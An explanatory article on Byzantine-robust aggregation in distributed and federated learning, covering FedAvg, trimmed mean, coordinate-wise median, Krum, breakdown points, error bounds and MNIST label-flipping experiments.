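# Byzantine-robust aggregation in distributed training: federated averaging, trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median

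## How distributed training combines updates, and what a Byzantine worker is

Byzantine-robust aggregation is the branch of distributed machine learning that deals with faulty or hostile updates. In distributed training, many machines train one model together, each on its own data, and a central server combines the updates they send. The server usually averages them, but a single bad update can move the average anywhere, so researchers have proposed many alternatives. Two of the simplest work on each model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the extreme values and averages the rest.

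### Gradient descent with a server and n workers

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the training data, and training means lowering that loss. Gradient descent does this in small steps. The gradient is a vector of d slopes that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves θ the opposite way.

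Now let n machines, the workers, hold N data points each. Worker i's loss Lᵢ(θ) is the average over its own N points, and the overall loss is the average of the Lᵢ. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the computation splits cleanly. In each round the server sends θ to all workers, worker i returns its gradient gᵢ = ∇Lᵢ(θ), and the server computes

θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

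where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One machine holding all nN points would have taken exactly the same step. In practice a worker usually estimates its gradient from a small random batch of its points. That is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and it adds noise to every gᵢ.

### FedAvg

Sending d numbers per worker at every step is cheap inside a data centre and expensive over a phone connection. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed federated averaging, or FedAvg, at Google for the phone case. They expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and phones that take part only while charging on an unmetered connection. Computation on the phone, by comparison, costs almost nothing, so FedAvg has each phone do more of it between uploads. A round has four steps:

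1. The server broadcasts the current model θ to the workers taking part, usually a random sample of those available.
2. Each worker starts from θ and runs SGD on its own Nᵢ data points, making E passes over them in batches of size b. That comes to E·Nᵢ/b local steps, and the worker ends with its own model θᵢ.
3. The worker uploads θᵢ or, equivalently, the change Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ. This vector is its update.
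4. The server takes the mean of the θᵢ, weighting each worker by its share of the data, Nᵢ/ΣNⱼ. The result is the new θ.

If every worker takes a single step over all its data, then θᵢ = θ − ηgᵢ, and taking the weighted mean of the θᵢ is equivalent to a step of ordinary distributed gradient descent. This no longer holds when workers take more local steps, and averaging the parameters of separately trained networks isn't guaranteed in general to give a good network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg starts all workers from the same parameters in every round, and in the experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds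 of communication than synchronised SGD.

The median and the trimmed mean change only step 4. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the usual gradient descent loop, except that the server takes the median or the trimmed mean of the gradients instead of the mean. The same substitution works in FedAvg without changing the local training. Workers can send either models or changes with the same result, because adding θ to every value also adds θ to the median and the trimmed mean.

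Under FedAvg, a phone with ten times as much data as another gets ten times the weight, while Yin and colleagues' definitions weight every worker equally. Equal weighting also prevents a worker from gaining influence by overstating how much data it holds, which the server can't check because it never sees the data. When every worker has the same N, the two methods give the same weights.

### From generals to gradients

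The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, but traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat. If senders fully control the contents of their messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The generals represent computer components, which can fail by sending conflicting information to different parts of a system.

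Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to SGD in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Their workers do not have to agree with one another, because they all report to one server, which the researchers assume is reliable, and receive the same θ back. The two-thirds threshold therefore does not apply, and the limit becomes one half. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Fixing by Mixing* that no general guarantee is possible once half the workers are Byzantine. If two camps of equal size send contradictory gradients, nothing in the messages shows which camp is honest. The limit is far lower for the average, since Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker who knows the other vectors can make any fixed weighted sum equal any vector it chooses.

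### Crashes, corrupted arithmetic, bad data and malice

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, for any reason. The mildest case is a crash, in which the worker stops and the server detects that nothing has arrived. Blanchard and colleagues count the missing vector as zero.

Hardware that keeps running but computes wrongly is harder to catch. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without an error signal, so the wrong value can pass into gradients and parameters while the loss looks normal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects companies' own reports of how often this happens in large training runs. Google reported that it disrupted Gemini training about every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six cases in a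 54-day run. ByteDance has warned that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every worker.

Some of these errors are enormous. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-parameter language model. The norm of its gradient, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs with faults in the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients. The errors can be this large because flipping a single exponent bit can multiply a value by 2⁶⁴. Such an outlier would barely change a median. Other hardware errors are small but do more harm. When Xia and colleagues injected faults into the query and key computations of a model's attention layers, the loss barely changed at the time, but these faults caused the largest deviations in loss at the end of training.

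A worker with bad data can be working correctly. It computes the gradient accurately, but mislabelled or deliberately poisoned examples make the loss wrong. The primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* groups nodes with corrupt data with machines that misbehave arbitrarily. Blanchard and colleagues go further and include biases in how data are distributed across machines among the practical causes of Byzantine failure. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because a worker with unusual data may be entirely honest.

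Malicious workers can coordinate their attacks. One possible aggregation rule has the server pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but fails against two. One attacker sends a vector far away, which pulls the average of all the vectors away from the honest ones. The second attacker sends that average itself, and the server picks it because the average always minimises the total squared distance. Yin and colleagues point out that attackers can also reduce accuracy considerably by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

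### The usual threat model and the goal

Most analyses use one set of assumptions to cover all these causes. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, where f is less than n/2, and δ = f/n is the Byzantine fraction. The same f workers are Byzantine throughout training, and the server does not know which they are. In each round, each of them can send any vector of d numbers. Whoever controls them knows the training data, the aggregation rule and the honest workers' updates, and can coordinate what they send. The server usually knows f, or an upper limit on it, because the trimmed mean uses that number to set how many values to drop.

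Few real attackers know so much. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) describes the Byzantine failure as a worst-case model of crashes, buggy or hacked software, and corrupted or crafted data. A guarantee against the worst case covers every milder one, so nobody has to predict which fault will occur. The drawback is that a rule may sacrifice performance to protect against attacks that no one can mount.

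Being hard to influence is also not enough. Yin and colleagues observe that a server which always outputs zero is perfectly immune to Byzantine workers and learns nothing. A useful guarantee has to bound the error of the trained model, and the standard target is the average loss of the honest workers:

L(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), summing over the honest workers only.

The sum excludes Byzantine workers because their data may be unreliable or adversarial, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) explains. Finding the true minimum of L is generally infeasible for neural networks, so many theorems give a weaker guarantee. They bound ‖∇L(θ)‖², the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model. A small value means that θ is close to a stationary point, where the honest gradient is zero. L weights every honest worker equally, including those with rare data,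 so a rule that discards a rare but honest update moves away from the target.

This goal concerns the model's overall performance. Keeping out backdoors is a separate goal. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants for a few chosen inputs while overall accuracy stays high. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that defences against general disruption often fail against such targeted attacks.

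### Why the server has only the updates to go on

In federated learning, the server cannot inspect a suspicious worker's data, because the design is meant to keep that data on the device. McMahan and colleagues specify that each local dataset is "never uploaded to the server". They also suggest sending updates through an anonymising network, since FedAvg does not require the sender's identity.

The server could also check workers by scoring each update against a clean dataset of its own. Some methods do this, but Ruan and colleagues note that such a dataset is often unavailable in practice. Replication, the classical way to handle faulty machines, is also a poor fit. According to Blanchard and colleagues, having every worker process the same data defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and if workers vote on an update without sharing the data, they cannot tell whether the update came from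 real data.

A company training inside its own data centre can rerun a doubtful calculation, because it owns both the machines and the data. Altenbernd and colleagues found that recomputing the latest training step after a suspicious update was an effective repair. Xia and colleagues routinely compute the vulnerable attention values twice, and their whole protection scheme adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. A server can't rerun calculations made on strangers' phones, so it must judge each of the n vectors it receives by its position relative to the others.

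### Heterogeneous data and G²

Judging updates by position works well if honest updates lie close together. They may not. For example, phones might jointly train a keyboard to predict the next word. One owner writes to family in British English, another sends American slang, and a third mostly types work email. Each phone computes a correct gradient, but the gradients point in different directions. Data are heterogeneous, or non-iid, when their distribution differs from worker to worker like this. When all workers draw from the same distribution, the data are homogeneous, and honest gradients differ only through sampling noise, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

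Heterogeneity gives a Byzantine worker cover. Allouah and colleagues describe how the server can confuse an incorrect gradient with a correct one from an honest worker whose data are unusual, and Gaucher and colleagues conclude that no bound on the error is possible without assuming some similarity among the honest workers. The most common assumption is that there is a constant G² such that, for every θ,

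(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G², again summing over the honest workers.

The left side is the mean squared distance between the honest gradients and their average. For example, a model might have one parameter and three honest workers whose gradients at some θ are 1, 2 and 6. Their average is 3, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 9, and the mean of those squared distances is 14/3, or about 4.7. G² must be at least that large, and at least as large as the corresponding mean at every other θ.

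That last requirement can fail even when honest workers agree completely on the best model. For example, two honest workers might have the losses θ²/2 and 3θ²/2, which are both lowest at θ = 0. Their gradients are θ and 3θ, and the average is 2θ. The mean squared distance is θ², which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, so no constant G² can bound it. Ruan and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust the simple bound, which fails for ordinary least-squares regression and excludes harmless cases in which different losses share a minimum. They use a wider condition, which replaces the right side with G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖² and so lets the disagreement grow with the honest gradient. In the two-worker example, ‖∇L(θ)‖² is 4θ², and the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1/4.

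Most papers assume G and B rather than derive them. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derived them for linear regression in which each honest worker's data follow their own true parameter. They found that G² is at most, up to a constant factor, the average squared distance between the workers' true parameters plus an error from noisy labels and limited samples. Giving each worker more fresh data per round shrinks this error and B², but doesn't change the distance between the true parameters. More typing would not remove the differences between the phone owners above. The result for B² assumes that inputs have the same covariance on every worker, which rules out differences in curvature like that between θ²/2 and 3θ²/2. If the covariance also varies between workers, more data may not make B² small.

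## Averaging, trimmed mean and median on the same numbers

An average is a fixed weighted sum, in which the server multiplies worker i's vector vᵢ by a weight λᵢ that it chose before seeing any vectors. Ordinary averaging sets every λᵢ to 1/n, and FedAvg sets it to the worker's share of the data. Blanchard and colleagues prove in two lines that a single Byzantine worker can control any such sum.

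### Why one worker controls a weighted average

Suppose worker n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector u. It sends

vₙ = (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁)/λₙ

and the server computes

λ₁v₁ + … + λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁ + λₙvₙ = u.

The honest workers' terms cancel, so the Byzantine worker can make the result any vector u. For example, if six honest workers all send 1.0 for some parameter, a seventh can send 7 × (−1.0) − 6.0 = −13, which makes the average −1.0 and reverses the training step. This works whenever the Byzantine worker's weight, λₙ, is not zero. The server could set λₙ to zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, it would first have to identify the Byzantine worker.

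The attacker must know the other vectors to make the result exactly u, but it can do damage without knowing them. If it adds a vector w to its own update, the result moves by λₙw, and nothing limits the size of w. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, point out that the attacker has to send a larger vector when there are more workers, and that a very large vector is easy to detect. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reject averaging a random subset of the updates as a defence because their threat model lets the attacker see the server's random choices.

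### The two robust rules by formula

The median and the trimmed mean escape this proof because their weights depend on the values that arrive. For each parameter, the server takes the n values it received and sorts them:

x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(n).

The median is the middle value, x((n+1)/2), when n is odd. When n is even, any number between the two middle values is a median, and the usual choice is their midpoint. The trimmed mean drops the b smallest and the b largest values and averages the rest:

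TM(b) = [x(b+1) + x(b+2) + … + x(n−b)] / (n − 2b).

The server chooses b, while f is the number of workers that are actually Byzantine. The usual choice is b = f. Yin and colleagues write the same rule with a fraction β = b/n, where 0 ≤ β < 1/2.

Averaging and the median are the two ends of this range. With b = 0 the server drops nothing, so TM(0) is the plain mean. If n is odd, the server can drop at most (n − 1)/2 values from each end, which leaves only the median. If n is even, it can drop at most n/2 − 1 from each end, which leaves the two middle values, whose average is the usual median. Each increase in b leaves the server fewer values to average.

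### Seven workers, two of them Byzantine

Let n = 7 and f = 2, and consider a single parameter. The five honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. Their mean, 1.0, is the value the server should ideally recover.

In the first case, both Byzantine workers send 100. The mean of all seven values is 205/7, or about 29.3. The sorted list is 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 100, 100, so the median is the fourth value, 1.1. The trimmed mean with b = 2 drops 0.6 and 0.9 from the low end and both 100s from the high end, then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 to get about 1.17.

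If both instead send 1.4, the same value as one of the honest workers, the mean falls to 7.8/7, or about 1.11. The median and trimmed mean do not change, because the fourth value is still 1.1 and the three values left after trimming are still 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4.

| Values dropped at each end | Result if both send 100 | Result if both send 1.4 | Byzantine workers needed to move the result without limit |
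|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 29.3 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 20.9 | 1.16 | 2 |
| 2 (trimmed mean with b = f) | 1.17 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 3 (median) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4 |

Against the second attack, the mean is closer to 1.0 than the trimmed mean. Trimming removes the same number of values from each end, so when all the bad values are high, the server also discards two honest low ones, and the average of the rest is too high. Sending 1.4 already gives the attackers all the influence they can get over the trimmed mean, so sending 100 gains them nothing more.

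The limit on that influence follows from the sorting. Let y(1) ≤ y(2) ≤ … be the honest values in order. Among the j smallest values received, at most f are Byzantine, so at least j − f are honest, and x(j) cannot be below y(j−f). It cannot be above y(j) either, because at least j honest values are that small. Hence

y(j−f) ≤ x(j) ≤ y(j).

The median and trimmed mean limit the attackers' influence but don't remove it. For the median in the example, j is 4, so the attackers can only move it within the range 0.9 to 1.1. For the trimmed mean, applying the same bound to the third, fourth and fifth values gives a range of about 0.83 to 1.17.

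The cap also depends on how much the honest workers disagree. If their values were −3, 0, 1, 2 and 5, the mean would still be 1.0, but each value would be ten times as far from it as before. Two large Byzantine values would then move the median to 2 and the trimmed mean to about 2.67. Both errors would be ten times as large as before, with the same number of attackers.

Some variants discard fewer honest values, but only when attackers send obvious outliers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proposed taking the median of each parameter and then averaging the n − f values nearest to it. When the two Byzantine values are 100, the five values nearest to the median of 1.1 are the honest ones, and their average is 1.0. When the Byzantine values are both 1.4, the rule keeps two of the three 1.4s and drops the honest 0.6, which gives 1.16.

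Xie and colleagues also tested such obvious outliers while training a digit-recognition network with 20 workers. They replaced six of the gradients with random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed, their variant performed as if there had been no attack, and the coordinate-wise median converged slightly more slowly. Like the 100s in the example, these outliers are easier to defend against, so the result is only weak evidence of how the methods handle attackers who stay close to the honest values.

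### Breakdown points

An estimate's breakdown point, in the definition that Davies and Gather use, is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate without limit. For the mean, replacing one of the n values is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n. For the median it is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, which gives four workers out of seven or four out of eight. An adversary therefore cannot move the median without limit as long as the Byzantine fraction δ is below one half.

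Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, counts the largest fraction of Byzantine workers that an estimate can tolerate, which is one worker fewer. This gives 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median of seven values. Both definitions describe the same behaviour, but published numbers can differ by 1/n depending on which one is used.

Loh states that no estimator that shifts with the data can tolerate more corrupted values than the median. Shifting with the data means that adding a number a to every value adds a to the estimate. The limit exists because, if an attacker adds a huge number to four of eight values, the server cannot tell which four are genuine, and no single estimate is close to both groups.

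The trimmed mean breaks down when more than b workers are Byzantine, so its breakdown point is (b + 1)/n. In the seven-worker example, suppose the worker that sent 0.6 also turns Byzantine and all three bad workers send 100. With b = 2, the server drops the two lowest values and two of the 100s, then averages 1.1, 1.4 and 100 to get about 34.2. The median is 1.4, the largest of the four remaining honest values. The surviving bad value has a weight of 1/3 in the trimmed mean, compared with 1/7 in the plain mean, because only three values remain after trimming.

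The trimmed mean therefore needs a good estimate of f, whereas the median needs only an honest majority. Chen and colleagues suggest that a server can estimate the number of faulty machines from past failure statistics. That may work for hardware faults, but past statistics will not include phones that an attacker has since taken over. Yang and colleagues say the estimate used in practice is typically a crude upper bound. Setting b too high is safer than setting it too low, but it discards more honest values. Yin and colleagues' error bounds are better for the trimmed mean than for the median when each worker has little data.

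Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion. It only distinguishes bounded error from unbounded error, and a bounded error can still be large enough to ruin a model. It also describes a single aggregation of fixed values. When honest workers' data differ, the trained model's error can become unbounded even if fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine.

### Sorting each parameter separately

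Averaging also works on one parameter at a time, but a worker's weight is the same for every parameter. With the trimmed mean and median, a worker's weight can change between parameters because each parameter's values are sorted separately. The worker in the middle for one parameter may be at the extreme for the next, so the median can combine values from many workers into a vector that none of them sent.

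Three honest workers with three parameters are enough to produce an odd result. They send

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

For each parameter, the server receives one 1 and two 0s, so the median is 0 and the output is the zero vector. With three workers, the trimmed mean with b = 1 is the same as the median, so it also outputs the zero vector. The mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the vectors are gradients, the mean changes all three parameters, while the median leaves them unchanged even though no worker is Byzantine and every worker reported a nonzero gradient.

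The three inputs are the corners of a triangle whose points all have coordinates that add up to 1. The mean is the triangle's centre, while the zero vector lies outside the triangle because its coordinates add up to 0. The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The plain mean of honest vectors always lies in their convex hull. The median and the trimmed mean guarantee only that, if b is at least f, each coordinate of the result lies between the smallest and largest honest values for that coordinate. The result therefore lies in a box around the honest vectors, and in this example the zero vector is a corner of that box.

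*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example in which a result outside the convex hull of the honest inputs is meaningless. Four computers, one of them faulty, have to agree on a vector of probabilities. The three honest computers propose (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If they settle each coordinate separately, they may agree on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). An honest computer proposed each entry, but the entries add up to 1/2, so the vector isn't a probability distribution. The entries of a gradient don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the problem is less severe in training.

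A rule that always stays inside the honest hull would need an impractical number of workers for a large model. Vaidya and Garg proved that their computers can guarantee this only if n is at least (d + 1)f + 1 and at least 3f + 1. The first condition also applies to a server, because it depends only on the vectors received. Suppose there are two parameters and three workers, and the vectors form a triangle. If any one worker might be Byzantine, the server must choose a point that lies on all three edges, and no such point exists. For a model with a million parameters, the condition requires more than a million workers for every Byzantine one. Every practical rule can therefore leave the hull under attack, but in the earlier three-worker example the median leaves it even without an attack.

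The result also depends on the choice of axes. Baringhaus and Grübel (2022), in *The quarter median*, note that the coordinate-wise median does not rotate with the data. If the axes were rotated so that one pointed along (1, 1, 1), all three vectors in the example would have the same value on that axis. The median would keep that value, and its coordinates on the original axes would again add up to 1. In a neural network, each parameter is an axis, so the server does not have to choose the axes. But two mathematically equivalent ways of writing the same model can lead to different updates. Rescaling a single parameter does not cause this problem, because the median rescales with it.

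Working on each parameter separately helps when faults corrupt individual numbers, for example while the updates travel over a network. Suppose each of seven workers has one wrong entry, each in a different position. All seven vectors are then faulty, but at least six of the seven values for every parameter are correct. The coordinate-wise median still works because it needs only a majority of correct values for each parameter. Xie and colleagues proved that any rule that outputs one of the received vectors fails in this setting.

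### Krum and the geometric median

Krum compares whole vectors and outputs one of them. For each vector, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the vector with the smallest total. In the seven-worker example, each value has three neighbours. If the Byzantine values are both 100, then 0.9 and 1.1 tie with a total of 0.14, and the server picks the value from the lower-numbered worker. If they are both 1.4, three workers share that value, its total falls to 0.09, and Krum outputs 1.4. Krum keeps each worker's coordinates together, but the vector it outputs reflects only one worker's data. MultiKrum instead averages several of the vectors with the lowest totals, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* reports that practitioners prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. Allouah and colleagues later proved a guarantee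 for every f below n/2, for a slight variant that counts the n − f nearest vectors.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. As Chen and colleagues note, minimising the total squared distance would give the mean. Without the square, every vector pulls on the result with the same strength at any distance, so moving an outlier further out does not increase its pull. For a single parameter this is the ordinary median, 1.1 in both attacks above. With more parameters it differs from the coordinate-wise median, because the geometric median rotates with the data. For the three vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. Vardi and Zhang, in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, give its breakdown point as 1/2. No formula gives it directly, so their method starts from a guess and repeatedly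 takes a weighted average of the vectors, with more weight on those nearer the current estimate.

### Running time

Averaging n vectors of d numbers takes on the order of nd operations. Xie and colleagues give dn log n for the coordinate-wise median if the server sorts the values for each parameter. A selection algorithm, which finds the middle value without sorting the rest, reduces the average-case time to the order of nd, the same as for the mean. For the trimmed mean, the server can use selection to find the two cut-off values, then add up the values between them in one more pass. An approximate geometric median takes close to nd operations, with an extra factor that grows slowly with the required precision.

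Krum is slower than averaging because it compares the workers' vectors in pairs. Blanchard and colleagues give its running time as n²(d + log n) for n workers and d parameters. With 100 workers and a million parameters, averaging takes about 100 million additions. Krum computes 4,950 distances, each over a million parameters, so it takes about 50 times as many steps.

Memory can matter more than time for the two coordinate-wise rules. An averaging server can keep a running total and delete each update after adding it, but to take a median it needs all n values of a parameter at once. If each number takes four bytes, the updates in this example fill 400 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a running total. The server can reduce the memory it needs by dividing the parameters among several machines, since the median of one parameter does not depend on any other.

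## Accuracy when all workers draw from the same distribution

The breakdown point shows only whether the error stays bounded. Yin and colleagues calculated how large it is in the easiest case, where the data on every honest worker come from the same distribution. With the trimmed mean, the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is of order

δ/√N + 1/√(nN),

and with the median it is of order

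δ/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N.

As before, n is the number of workers, δ the Byzantine fraction and N the number of data points per worker. Both formulas leave out constant factors, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters, d.

### From gradient error to model error

The best possible model, θ*, has the lowest expected loss on a new data point from the shared distribution. Even without Byzantine workers, training usually produces a model slightly different from θ*, because the nN data points represent the distribution imperfectly.

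The formulas apply to losses that are smooth and strongly convex. A loss is strongly convex with constant λ if it curves upward at least as much as the bowl λ‖θ‖²/2 in every direction, so it has a single minimum. It is smooth with constant K if moving θ by some distance changes the gradient by at most K times that distance. Suppose the server's combined gradient is never more than Δ away from the true one. With a learning rate of 1/K, the model after T rounds satisfies

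‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(K + λ))^T · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + 2Δ/λ.

The starting error shrinks by a fixed proportion each round. If K is ten times λ, for example, less than 1% of it remains after 50 rounds. The other term, 2Δ/λ, does not shrink with more training, so the model's final accuracy depends on the accuracy of the aggregation rule.

The bound Δ has to hold for every θ at once because workers reuse the same N points in every round. Byzantine workers who know those points could steer training towards a θ at which the honest gradients happen to be misleading. Yin and colleagues therefore bounded the error on a fine grid of values of θ and used smoothness to extend the bound to the values in between.

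Neural network losses aren't convex, so for them the theorem guarantees only that the true gradient's length is at most √2·Δ at some round. The model may then be near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Yin, Chen and colleagues showed in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) that Byzantine workers can create a fake local minimum near a saddle point even when the server uses a robust rule. The paper's remedy is to add random perturbations to the model and check how far it then moves.

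### What each term measures

Let σ be the standard deviation of one parameter's gradient from a single data point. An honest worker averages N such gradients, so the average has a standard deviation of σ/√N.

The term 1/√(nN) is the sampling error that plain averaging would have with n honest workers. Proving that the median also benefits from all n workers' data took some effort, because standard techniques showed only that it is as accurate as an estimate from one honest worker.

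The term δ/√N is the bias that Byzantine workers can cause. Suppose the honest values follow a bell curve and 10% of all workers send huge numbers. The median of all values is then the 56th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.14 standard deviations above their mean. The trimmed mean drops the huge numbers along with the lowest 11% of the honest values, so the average of the rest is 0.21 standard deviations too high. The standard deviation of the honest values is σ/√N, so the bias shrinks with more data per worker, but not with more workers if the same fraction of them is Byzantine.

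The median's extra term, 1/N, comes from skewness. Gradient descent needs the mean of the honest gradients, and in a skewed distribution a long tail on one side pulls the mean away from the median. Averaging over N points reduces the skew, because such averages approach a bell curve, whose mean and median are equal. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how much skew remains. It compares the distribution of a worker's average with a bell curve, and the probability of falling below any given value differs between them by at most 0.4748γ/√N, where

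γ = E|X − μ|³/σ³

and X is the gradient from one data point, with mean μ. The mean can therefore be away from the middle of the workers' values by a share of the workers of order γ/√N. Those values have a spread of σ/√N, so the distance between mean and median is of order σγ/N. If X has an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, the median is too low by about 1/(3N).

Adding workers does not remove this bias, because every honest worker's value comes from the same skewed distribution. The trimmed mean has a similar bias, but with b = f it discards only a fraction 2δ of the values, and the δ/√N term already accounts for the bias. The bound is also loose for some data, because γ, which Yin and colleagues call the absolute skewness, is at least 1 even for a symmetric distribution, whose mean and median are equal.

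The table shows the three terms for δ = 0.1.

| Workers (n) | Points per worker (N) | δ/√N | 1/√(nN) | 1/N (median only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

With ten points per worker, the extra term is about three times as large as either of the others. These numbers are only a rough guide to actual errors because they leave out the constants.

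The term 1/N is larger than 1/√(nN) whenever there are more workers than data points per worker. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, consider this quite likely in practice. The 1/N term matters less when the fraction δ of Byzantine workers is large, because it is larger than δ/√N only if N is below 1/δ². With 10% Byzantine workers, N would have to be below 100.

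### Assumptions about the gradients

The median's guarantee requires gradients with bounded variance and bounded γ, so their third moments are finite. The trimmed mean's guarantee requires sub-exponential gradients, whose extreme values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. This assumption is stronger because it makes every moment finite. A gradient whose probability density falls like 1/|x|⁵ satisfies the median's condition but not the trimmed mean's.

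The trimmed mean's proof shows why the extremes matter. Let t be the error of the honest workers' average, s the largest error of any single honest worker, and β = b/n the fraction that the server trims from each end. Starting from the sum of the honest values, trimming removes at most 2βn of them, and at most δn Byzantine values survive. If β is at least δ, the surviving Byzantine values can't be further out than the most extreme honest one. Dividing by the number of values left gives

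error ≤ (t + 3βs)/(1 − 2β).

When the tails are sub-exponential, s is close to 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. With heavier tails, one honest worker might send a very large value, and Byzantine workers could then send values almost as large without the server trimming them all.

The median's theorem has a restriction that rules out most neural networks. It requires

δ + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − δ))) + 0.4748S/√N < 1/2,

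where S is the upper bound on γ and the logarithm grows slowly with n, N and the size of the parameter space. The square root is below 1/2 only if there are more than four times as many workers as parameters, even before the logarithm. A model with a million parameters would need millions of workers. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to d.

### The limit for any rule

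Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the terms δ/√N and 1/√(nN), no matter how much the machines communicate. The term 1/√(nN) is a standard limit on how precisely anyone can estimate a mean from nN noisy points.

The proof of the δ/√N term uses two situations that the server can't tell apart. The data are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both, but the mean is μ₁ in one and μ₂ in the other. When the mean is μ₁, the Byzantine workers send the kinds of data that would be more common if it were μ₂, and vice versa. If the two means are close enough, a fraction δ of the workers can make up the whole difference, so the messages have the same distribution either way. The server's estimate must then be wrong by at least half the gap between the means in one of the two situations. The Byzantine workers can hide a gap of at least 2δσ/√N, so the unavoidable error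 is at least δσ/√N.

Yin and colleagues simplify the proof by assuming that each worker becomes Byzantine independently with probability δ, so the number of Byzantine workers, f, varies around δn. They believe the result also holds for a fixed f.

Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d, the trimmed mean reaches this limit if b is at least f and not many times larger. The median reaches it without knowing f, but only when 1/N is no larger than the other terms. Zhao and colleagues found a rule that avoids both drawbacks under a sub-exponential assumption. Like the method for the geometric median, it repeatedly computes a weighted average, but it gives full weight to every update within a distance T of the current estimate and a weight of T divided by the distance to any update further away. The result is the mean when T is very large and the geometric median when T is very small.

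This rule also loses less accuracy when almost half the workers are Byzantine. The trimmed mean's error bound is divided by 1 − 2β, the fraction of values left after trimming, which multiplies the bound by ten at δ = β = 0.45. For Zhao and colleagues' rule, the factor is 1/√(1 − 2δ), or about three. The server doesn't need the value of f, but it has to choose T in proportion to the noise in the honest gradients.

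### Label-flipping tests on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by splitting its 60,000 training images at random among the workers. Byzantine workers computed gradients correctly but from wrong labels, with each label y replaced by 9 − y. In a separate test, each worker trained a complete model on its own, and the server combined the models once. The Byzantine worker in that test trained on random labels.

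| Test | Workers | Byzantine | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, combined once | 10 | 1 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | – |

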